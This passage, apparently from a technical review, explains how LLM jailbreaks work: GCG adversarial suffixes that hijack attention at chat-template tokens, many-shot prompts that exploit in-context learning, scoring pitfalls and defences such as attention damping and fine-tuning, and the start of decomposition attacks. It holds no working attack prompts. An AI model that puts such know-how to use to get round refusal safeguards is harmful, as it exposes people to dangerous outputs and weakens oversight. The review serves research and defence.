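| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The introduction's figures correspond roughly to the last column, where the attack gets several tries at each request. The 84% is close to the result for GPT-3.5 and far above the one for GPT-4. The 2.1% is for Claude 2 alone, while Claude 1 was about as vulnerable as GPT-4. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a separate filter in Claude's chat interface, so the filter, rather than the model's own refusals, may have caused some of the attack's failures there.

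These results settled that an automatic search could break aligned models, which earlier attempts had mostly failed to do. They left open how a string of near-gibberish could have this effect. A few suffixes contained readable fragments, including one that amounted to an instruction to begin with an agreeable word, but most offered no such clue. (The gibberish also makes many suffixes easy for a filter to spot, a point for the discussion of defences.)

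### What happens to attention

Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. At the last position, each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including that one, and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights add up to 1, so any weight a head gives the suffix is unavailable for the request.

Arditi and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen 1.8B, using one suffix that reliably jailbroke it. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the model's activations lined up strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, this refusal signal fell to about the level of harmless requests. The random-suffix results rule out that any extra text would have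 had the same effect.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended mostly to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. This suggests that the suffix drew their attention away from the request, so they carried less information about its harmfulness to the end of the prompt.

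This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one suffix and one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. They also observed the change in attention without reversing it, so their experiment doesn't show that the change caused the jailbreak.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each fitted to a single harmful instruction, and combined them with 741 instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They graded the replies from 0 to 1 with a trained classifier from the StrongREJECT project, and counted scores of 0.65 or more as successes and 0.35 or less as failures.

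Most of these suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, even though each was optimized on only one, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The share of instructions on which a suffix succeeds is its *generality* (called "universality" in the paper). Because generality varied so much, the researchers could ask what the better suffixes had in common. The 1,200 suffixes are not fully independent. Some are closely related because they came from only 300 runs of the search, with extra suffixes saved during the runs.

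### Cutting the link and restoring it

A suffix could influence the reply by several routes. The chat-template tokens can attend to it, and so can each word of the reply as the model writes it. To find out which route matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues used *attention knockout*, which sets the attention from one group of tokens to another to zero in every layer. They cut one route at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks and counted how many then failed.

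Preventing the chat-template tokens from attending to the suffix made nearly every attack fail, while blocking the other routes only occasionally had an effect. So the suffix acts at the chat-template tokens, where other research had already found the refusal signal.

The suffix must do more than produce the first few words of the reply, even though the search optimized only for those words. The researchers tested this by writing an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and then cutting the same link. If the knockout had only removed an opening such as "Sure", supplying one should have let the attacks succeed, but for most suffixes more than 60% still failed. This fits the earlier result that Qi and colleagues' retraining helped much less against GCG than against prefill attacks.

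The knockout shows that the link is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching. They made 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same harmful instruction, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They copied the attention layers' outputs at the chat-template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the failed attack then succeeded. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply made the attacks succeed slightly more often.

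Kwon's warning about patches that merely disturb the model applies less here. A random disturbance might break a refusal, but it is unlikely to make the model write an answer that a classifier grades as harmful and useful. However, the patch doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution, because it copied everything that attention had gathered at those positions, including whatever came from the request.

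### Measuring dominance

To measure that contribution, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up what attention delivers to the last template token. In layer $\ell$, the attention output $Y^{(\ell)}$ at that token is a sum of vectors $Y_i^{(\ell)}$, one from each position $i$ it can attend to. The *dominance* of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T^{(\ell)}=\frac{\big\langle\sum_{i\in T}Y_i^{(\ell)},\;Y^{(\ell)}\big\rangle}{\lVert Y^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}.$$

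The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Dominance measures how much of the total output a group supplies, along the direction of that total. The dominances of all the positions add up to 1.

Suppose the kite question contributes (1, 0), the suffix contributes (2, 4) and everything else contributes nothing. The total is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The question's dominance is $(1\times3+0\times4)/25=0.12$, and the suffix's is $(2\times3+4\times4)/25=0.88$. The model's reply then depends almost entirely on the suffix.

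Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern. In one example with a successful suffix, the request's dominance began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. In some layers, the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of message ending, including random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and handwritten instructions that demanded compliance. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of the others, including the handwritten jailbreaks. Such extreme dominance, which they call *hijacking*, therefore seems to be characteristic of GCG and not of jailbreaks in general.

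Suffixes with higher average dominance at layer 20 also tended to be more general. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Dominance in the first and last layers showed no such relation. The pattern held even among prompts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of successful jailbreaks. The correlation is moderate, however, and squaring it suggests that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' generality ranking.

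One of those causes may be position. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) examined successful attacks that placed the optimised text before the request. In most layers, attention stayed mainly on the request, yet the model complied. The study measured attention from the opening words of the reply, not from the template tokens, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But an attack of this family can evidently succeed without drawing most of the attention, and hijacking may depend partly on the optimised text being next to the position that determines whether the model complies.

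These results help place the failure mostly at the second point in the earlier list, between recognising harm and refusing. A suffix comes after the request, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the request's tokens are exactly the same with or without the suffix. Any recognition of harm that the model has reached by the end of the kite question is still there. The suffix interferes with getting that information to the tokens where the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues mention another group's related finding that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

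The suppression may be incomplete even at the end of the prompt. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes two groups of attention heads that respond about equally to the words of a harmful request. The text that a jailbreak adds strongly suppressed one group and strongly activated the other, leaving them about three standard deviations apart. If that holds for GCG suffixes too, some heads still detect harm while the heads that contribute to refusal are suppressed.

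### Three families under one method

Ben-Tov and colleagues also generated suffixes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the same search and scored them with the same judge, so the models can be compared. They tested a defence on all three models. For each prompt, the defence finds the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the chat-template tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their strength. It requires neither retraining nor identifying which part of the message is the suffix.

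| | Gemma 2 (2B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generality of a suffix | 11% | 2% | 35% |
| Attack success before damping | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack success after damping | 9% | 24% | 16% |

The 60% figure is identical because the researchers built each test set of 1,500 prompts from 60% known successes, 20% known failures and 20% borderline cases. It does not measure how vulnerable the models are, so only the drop is informative.

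The drop is good causal evidence that hijacking matters outside Gemma. Damping a few attention links removed between 60% and 84% of the successes, and lowered the models' scores by about one point or less on a standard knowledge test and about two points or less on a helpfulness test. However, all of the suffixes came from searches on the undamped models. A search on the damped models might find suffixes that work some other way.

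An average suffix for Qwen worked on about seventeen times as many instructions as one for Llama. The families' safety training could explain this gap, but so could model size, since suffixes were less general for each larger model, from Qwen at 1.5 billion parameters to Llama at 8 billion. Three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Damping also left the most successes on Llama. Perhaps suffixes for Llama depend less on dominating attention, or their influence is spread over more links than the strongest 1%. The results can't distinguish these explanations because most of the internal analysis, including the knockout, the patching and the comparison with other kinds of text, used only Gemma. The link between dominance and generality also appeared on Qwen, with a correlation of 0.62, but the paper reports no such correlation for Llama, so the whole account may not carry over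 to that model.

### Counting refusals and reading answers

GCG's success rate is unusually easy to overestimate. The search optimizes for an agreeable opening, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases can count a response as a successful jailbreak because of that opening alone.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks by matching refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether each reply was harmful. The requests in this table come from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' benchmark.

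| Model | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% |

Phrase matching overstated the success rate by about 30 percentage points on both small models, compared with GPT-4o's count. It failed completely on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, because the model's written reasoning rarely contains the expected refusal phrases even when it isn't helping.

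Other studies found errors in the same direction. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that phrase matching tracked human judgments poorly, and that jailbreaks that look successful often fail because the reply is full of irrelevant material. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which used a different attack, Gemma 4 failed to refuse 33.9% of the time but gave a harmful answer only 12.3% of the time.

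Measured success rates still depend on the judge when a model replaces phrase matching. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a GCG success rate on Mistral 7B of 41.0% when scored by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and 16.0% when scored by a second judge that read the whole response.

Some arithmetic shows when this matters most. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $R$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $F$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, its *false positive rate*. The measured rate is

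$$m=Rs+F(1-s).$$

Mu reports $F$ separately for each judge because it directly affects the measured rate, as the formula shows. With a fairly good judge ($R=0.9$, $F=0.05$), a true rate of 60% is measured as 56%, but a true rate of 4% is measured as 8.4%, more than double. The more robust the model, the larger the share of its measured failures that may be the judge's mistakes, so the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B is much less certain in relative terms than the 62.6% for Qwen.

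Tan and colleagues also tested requests for harmful code. The success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 39.9% to 63.4% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 4.0% to 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that models are worse at recognising harmful intent in coding tasks. That would be an instance of mismatched generalization.

### Does size protect a model?

The success rates in that table fall as the models get bigger, and Tan and colleagues conclude that size is the reason. They argue that a larger model has a more complicated loss surface, so the search gets stuck more easily.

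Results from three models can't support this conclusion. Each model comes from a different developer with its own training methods, and the largest is also the only reasoning model. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an agreeable opening may come well before the decision to comply or refuse. To save computation, the researchers also tested fewer than a tenth as many candidates for each suffix as Zou and colleagues had. A search this short would make large models look safe even if they only take longer to break.

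A better test varies model size within one family. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG on Pythia models from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. In most of their tests, they trained the models to classify text, for instance as spam or ordinary email, and counted a success when a suffix turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so these tests did not measure refusal.

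Size alone did not reliably protect models in these tests. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues found that refusal was the exception. When they attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, each larger model was more robust than the last. They credit safety training, because in separate experiments larger models learned more from each example of an attack. Their result supports the trend Tan and colleagues saw, but their explanation differs. Larger models seem to benefit more from safety training, but size guarantees little robustness without it.

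The same experiment casts doubt on Tan and colleagues' highest figure, 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before any attack, that model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests that Howe and colleagues gave it, compared with 98.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Howe and colleagues therefore counted only requests that a model had refused beforehand. Tan and colleagues used different requests, but some of their 62.6% may be requests that the model would have answered without a suffix.

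Many factors besides model size matter. Eddoubi and colleagues ran the standard suffix attack on five chat models, all of about 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% |

Size can't explain a spread from 11% to 94% among models of the same size. The comparison between Vicuna and Llama 2 is especially useful because this version of Vicuna was built from the Llama 2 base model, so the two share an architecture but differ in their later training.

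*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also reports that the same GCG search succeeded 41.0% of the time on Mistral 7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and not at all on Llama 3.1 8B. Eddoubi and colleagues broke the same Qwen model 45% of the time, nearly seven times as often. This gap is a good reason not to compare success rates between papers that used different searches, requests and judges.

Studies of other attacks from 2026 also don't establish a simple relationship between model size and vulnerability. In *JailBound* (2026), a middle-sized model was the most vulnerable of those tested in each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to resist better, with a correlation of −0.64, but it tested only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Suffix attacks still work on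 some recent and fairly large models, and *SALSA* (2026) reports successes on open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Hofer and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of model size from that of reasoning, although they studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They took attack strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other models. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Software could check this directly, so the figures don't depend on a judge's opinion. The two columns show results for strings fitted to one task and strings fitted to many.

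| Target | Fitted to one task | Fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Increasing model size sevenfold, from 32 billion to 235 billion parameters, lowered attack success by 0.3 points in one column and 6.4 in the other. Adding reasoning to the larger model lowered it by a further 2.7 and 7.3 points. Both effects are small compared with the drop from Qwen models to models outside that family.

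The low figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025 and since replaced, measure how well suffixes fitted to other models transfer to them. Outside researchers can't run the gradient search directly on these two models because their weights aren't public, so the figures don't show how well a suffix fitted to them would work.

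## Many-shot prompting

Unlike most adversarial suffixes, a many-shot prompt is readable and can be written without computing gradients. It works through in-context learning, an ability that developers want their models to have, and becomes gradually more effective as examples are added.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually translate it, even without an instruction to do so. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and more examples usually improve the results.

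A many-shot jailbreak teaches compliance through the same ability. When the kite question follows a long run of dialogues about banned paper toys, refusal training makes an apology more likely, but the dialogues make an explanation more likely because every earlier question got one. A few hundred dialogues can outweigh the training, though a few may have little effect.

The dialogue format may add to the effect. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that during training, the text under the assistant's label in the chat template usually shows the behaviour the developer wants. An attacker who puts forbidden answers under that label gives the model false evidence about how the assistant behaves. Ordinary chat apps don't let users insert invented turns, so the standard attack requires API access.

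The examples also come before the request, so unlike a suffix, they can change the vectors at the request's tokens. A many-shot prompt could therefore change how the model represents the request, or it could affect only which reply the model chooses.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how the probability of a harmful reply changed as they added examples. They used the negative log-likelihood, $-\log P$, the same kind of measure as the GCG loss. Averaged over many requests, it followed the curve

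$$-\mathbb E[\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n\text{ examples})]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The constant $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches as the number of examples grows. If $K$ is zero, the logarithm of the curve is $\log C-\alpha\log n$, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$.

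The table uses invented numbers, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. The percentages convert each value back into a probability.

| Examples | $C=8$ | $C=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 64 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) |
| 1,024 | 0.25 (78%) | 0.5 (61%) |

Doubling $C$ makes the attack look much weaker at any fixed length, but it only quadruples the number of examples needed to reach a given value, from 64 to 256 for a value of 1. Halving the slope increases the number far more, to 4,096 for the same value with $C=8$ and $\alpha=0.25$. With $\alpha=0$, extra examples have no effect.

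Anil and colleagues used this measure for their forecasts because it picks up changes even when the attack almost never succeeds. But it scores one particular written reply, and a model might comply in different words, so they also sampled real replies.

### What the founding study found

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. One set of requests covered four categories of malicious use. Another copy of Claude 2.0 was prompted to distinguish refusals from potentially harmful replies. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

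| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts. Insulting behaviour was much easier to elicit. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

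A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The many-shot attack with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 2.0. The best other attack in HarmBench's original tests of that model succeeded 2% of the time.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" compared five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) only on yes-or-no questions about personality, such as whether the model agrees with a psychopathic statement. All five gave the undesirable answer nearly every time after enough examples, generally around 128, so this test can't show which was the most robust. The test is also easy for the attacker, because agreeing with a nasty statement takes one word and no forbidden knowledge. Llama 2 accepted only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many examples it could receive.

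Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack is simply in-context learning applied to bad behaviour. To check, they measured in-context learning on six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the base model behind Claude 2.0, and found that it also followed power laws. This is suggestive, but they also show mathematically that different processes can produce the same curve.

They imagined a single attention head that averages over the examples, with the rest of the model depending on the examples only through that average, $h_n$. In one dimension, if each example contributes an amount with mean $v$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. For a smooth function $f$ that turns the average into a probability of compliance,

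$$\mathbb E[f(h_n)]\approx f(v)+\frac{f''(v)\,\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The gap between the current probability and its limit $f(v)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, a power law with $\alpha=1$, so plain averaging is enough to produce a power law. The paper derives the same exponent from a second, unrelated mechanism, in which the attention a head gives to the prompt's first token shrinks as the prompt grows. Researchers therefore can't identify the mechanism from the shape of the curve alone, and Anil and colleagues left it to others to test whether real models work in either way.

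Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, because they learned faster from each one. Howe and colleagues found, by contrast, that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were more robust against GCG. Size doesn't always affect how fast a model learns from examples, however. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changed only the height of the learning curve, not its slope, fitted two harmless tasks well but failed on the psychopathy questions.

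### A lower start and the same slope

Ordinary refusal training made harmful replies less likely when the prompt contained no examples, which corresponds to a higher $C$ in the curve. It did not reduce $\alpha$, so each further example helped the attacker as much as before.

Anil and colleagues then trained models against the attack, using many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples followed by a good reply, and tested them with up to 30 examples. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning again raised the curve and left its slope largely unchanged. That may be enough for a model with a short context window, which can't hold enough examples for the attack to work, but a longer window makes the attack possible again.

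Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation. They treat the model as if it were weighing hypotheses about what kind of text it is reading. With two hypotheses, that the assistant in the text complies ($+$) or refuses ($-$), Bayes' theorem gives the odds after $n$ compliant examples:

$$\frac{\Pr(+\mid n)}{\Pr(-\mid n)}=\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{n}.$$

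Here $\rho$ is the *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before any examples, and $P$ is the probability of one such example under each hypothesis. (The version that the researchers fitted to data also adjusts how much an example counts.)

Suppose the toy assistant starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 in favor of the compliant hypothesis, and each dialogue is ten times as probable under that hypothesis. Four dialogues make the odds even. If further refusal training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the model is a hundred times less likely to treat a bare question as part of a compliant transcript, but the attacker needs only two more dialogues to make the odds even again. To make each example less persuasive, training would have to change the ratio $P_+/P_-$.

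Arora and colleagues compared the base Llama 3.1 8B model with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the harmful hypothesis levelled off at a high value in both models.

They also tested the formula on seven trained models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It fit the curves about as well as the power law and two other formulas, with an average error of 0.163 against 0.168 for the power law. None of the formulas fit every model well. The Bayesian one had an error of 0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.29 on Gemma 2B. Since formulas without any Bayesian basis fit equally well, the researchers don't claim that language models reason this way.

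The two laws also predict different effects from extra training. Under the Bayesian law, lowering the prior means the attacker needs a fixed number of additional examples, while under the power law, raising $C$ multiplies the number needed. Neither change gives lasting protection if the context window keeps growing.

Training can change more than the prior, though. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial data and found that preference training, which rewards one answer over another, also changed the probability the models assigned to examples of each kind, more than supervised training did. It also damaged the models' knowledge of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

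### Defences against the attack

Anil and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on Claude 2.0, using attacks with 205 example dialogues. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%. Putting a warning before the first dialogue and another after the final question lowered the rate to 2%.

The contrast makes some sense if examples are evidence, since 20 refusals can't do much against ten times as many compliant replies. A warning is an instruction, which a model can follow without counting examples. But the experiment doesn't show that this is why the warning worked. The researchers also didn't measure how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, so the 2% may have come with more of those refusals.

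Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more hopeful conclusion about training. They combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The first removes the real role labels from user input, so an attacker has to imitate them with made-up ones. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end with a good reply. Half of those attacks used made-up labels.

The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, found appropriate after up to 48 examples.

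| Requests | Original | Labels removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do. On three of the four sets, extra examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. On the first harmful set, the likelihood still rose with extra examples, but more slowly.

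Ackerman and Panickssery report that the model generalised to new cases only when its training data included attacks with made-up labels. They are less sure about the success of removing labels, because Llama 3.1 8B is small and may have failed to read the imitation labels as a conversation. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels did not affect the slope in Claude 2.0.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, at least on a task where it had to work out a rule about ones and zeros. Anil and colleagues had worried that blocking the attack might require weakening in-context learning in general. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before. Judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations, apparently because of their style.

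This defence may not hold for longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts of no more than 8,192 tokens and project that attacks on the first harmful set would start working again at around 32,000 tokens, which they take to be about four times the model's limit. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so if the projection is right, the defence would fail well within the range the model accepts.

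### Examples or mere length

A prompt with hundreds of harmful dialogues is very long, and length alone might weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the harmful dialogues. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked directly, and placed filler before them, such as harmful dialogues, harmless dialogues, ordinary prose and meaningless text. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

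The total length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples, and the topic of the examples made little difference. In the Llama models, harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones. Success peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and rose again near the models' maximum length, whereas a power law predicts a steady rise.

The prompts in the main experiments also opened with an instruction that pushed the model towards misbehaviour, so these results don't show that padding alone defeats refusal. When Kim and colleagues used an innocent instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The padding may have helped the hostile instruction work without being an attack itself.

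In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as the in-context learning account predicts, but further training reversed this order. Kim and colleagues note that Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Such training might teach a model to recognise a long run of harmful dialogues without helping it much when a prompt of the same length contains something else.

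In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) also surrounded harmful requests with long harmless text and compared this with a many-shot attack. They used 80 requests from HarmBench and a classifier that counted an attack as successful only if the reply carried out the request.

| Model | Direct request | Many-shot attack | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
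| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

The many-shot attack roughly doubled the success rate on Llama and Gemini, had no effect on Qwen, and made Mistral's responses far less harmful than a direct request did. The long harmless text raised the success rate on Qwen but barely raised it on Gemini. These differences suggest that length doesn't explain the many-shot attack, but the evidence is weak because the test covered only four models and one version of each attack. Some of the low many-shot figures may also come from models losing track of the task rather than refusing it.

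Shah and colleagues also found that long harmless text weakened refusal much less when the request came last, as it does in a many-shot prompt. On Llama 3.1, text unrelated to the request had little effect, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' success with meaningless text on the same model family. The results may differ because the two studies arranged their prompts differently.

Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0 provide better evidence that content matters. When the request was about deception, examples of deception worked, but the same number of examples drawn only from discrimination did not, so length can't explain the difference.

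Long prompts also cause problems unrelated to any pattern of compliance. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested language models working as agents and found that padding the prompt changed their refusal rates unpredictably. Some models refused much more often after a certain amount of padding, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. In several models, general performance had dropped sharply by the time the prompt reached about 100,000 tokens, even when the model accepted more than a million.

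*LongGuard* (2026) studied *guardrail models*, separate classifiers that check text for harmful content. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe samples they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe samples hardly changed. Most of the loss came from dilution. When harmless filler surrounded the unsafe passage, the share caught fell from 76% to 25%. When repeats of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the classifiers caught 42 percentage points more at the longest length than they did with harmless filler.

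A guardrail should detect a prompt full of harmful dialogues more easily than one harmful request inside a long harmless document, where the surrounding text dilutes the request. The two kinds of prompt probably also work differently, with the dialogues giving the model a pattern to follow and the harmless text making the request less prominent. A many-shot prompt could have both effects to some degree.

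### What happens inside the model

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tracked how a model's internal activity for the same harmful request changed as the number of examples grew. It plotted that activity along the main axes of variation among prompts used to separate harmful from harmless requests. With one example, the points lay mostly in the harmful region and the model refused. With more examples, the points moved steadily towards the harmless region, and those for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order along the way.

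This gradual movement is consistent with the gradual rise in attack success. It doesn't settle whether the model stops representing the request as harmful or only stops refusing it, because an axis that separates harmful from harmless requests may track either harmfulness or refusal. This kind of plot also doesn't show that the movement caused the model to comply.

Anil and colleagues also studied how a model internally represents the dialogue format. They computed a direction that separates the vectors for the user and assistant labels, then replaced those labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the vectors for the new words lined up with the correct roles along that direction. A model can therefore learn who is speaking from context alone, which may be why changing the labels didn't stop the attack on Claude 2.0.

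Ackerman and Panickssery tried to use such directions as a defence by marking the attacker's text internally as coming from the user. Small changes had no effect, and larger ones disrupted both the attack and the model's normal use of context.

There is little direct evidence about model activations under many-shot prompts, and even less that compares model families. Arora and colleagues inferred priors from output probabilities without examining activations. Kim and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen but measured only success rates, and they say they have a limited understanding of the mechanism. None of this work compares the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma under the same many-shot prompts.

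*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different attack, but it suggests what such a comparison might find. The attack uses no example dialogues. It takes a short phrase that invites the model to continue and moves it to another part of the prompt. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between a prompt the model refused and one it answered, to find the heads that mattered most.

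They then switched those heads off one at a time. They called a head a *safety head* if switching it off made the attack succeed more often, and a *continuation head* if switching it off made the attack succeed less often. In Llama 2, the attack worked on 16.0% of one set of requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The two groups had opposite effects, but the researchers limited replies to 32 tokens, so the judge evaluated only the start of each answer.

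Deng and colleagues also used the reply inversion test, in which the model must give an agreeable answer if a request is harmful. The table shows how often each model correctly identified harmful requests as the researchers changed the strength of its safety heads.

| Strength of safety heads | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 44.6% |

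Llama 2 was much worse at recognising harm without its safety heads, but Qwen2.5 did just as well with its safety heads off. Strengthening Qwen2.5's safety heads made it give the negative answer even when the request was harmful, so they seem to carry out refusal.

Many-shot prompts might produce a similar contest, since they give a model hundreds of compliant replies to continue. If they weakened the same heads, Llama 2 might stop recognising the request as harmful, while Qwen2.5 might recognise it and answer anyway. Deng and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts, so this is a guess.

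## Decomposition into harmless-looking parts

A decomposition attack never puts the forbidden request in the model's input, unlike an adversarial suffix or a many-shot prompt, which both leave it where a safeguard has some chance of catching it.

### Three roles

In a decomposition attack, a planner splits the task into parts, a capable model answers them, and a combiner assembles the answers. One weak model without safeguards often does both the planning and the combining, though a person could do either. In the toy example, the planner writes the questions about wood, knots and tails, and the combiner turns the assistant's answers into instructions for the kite.

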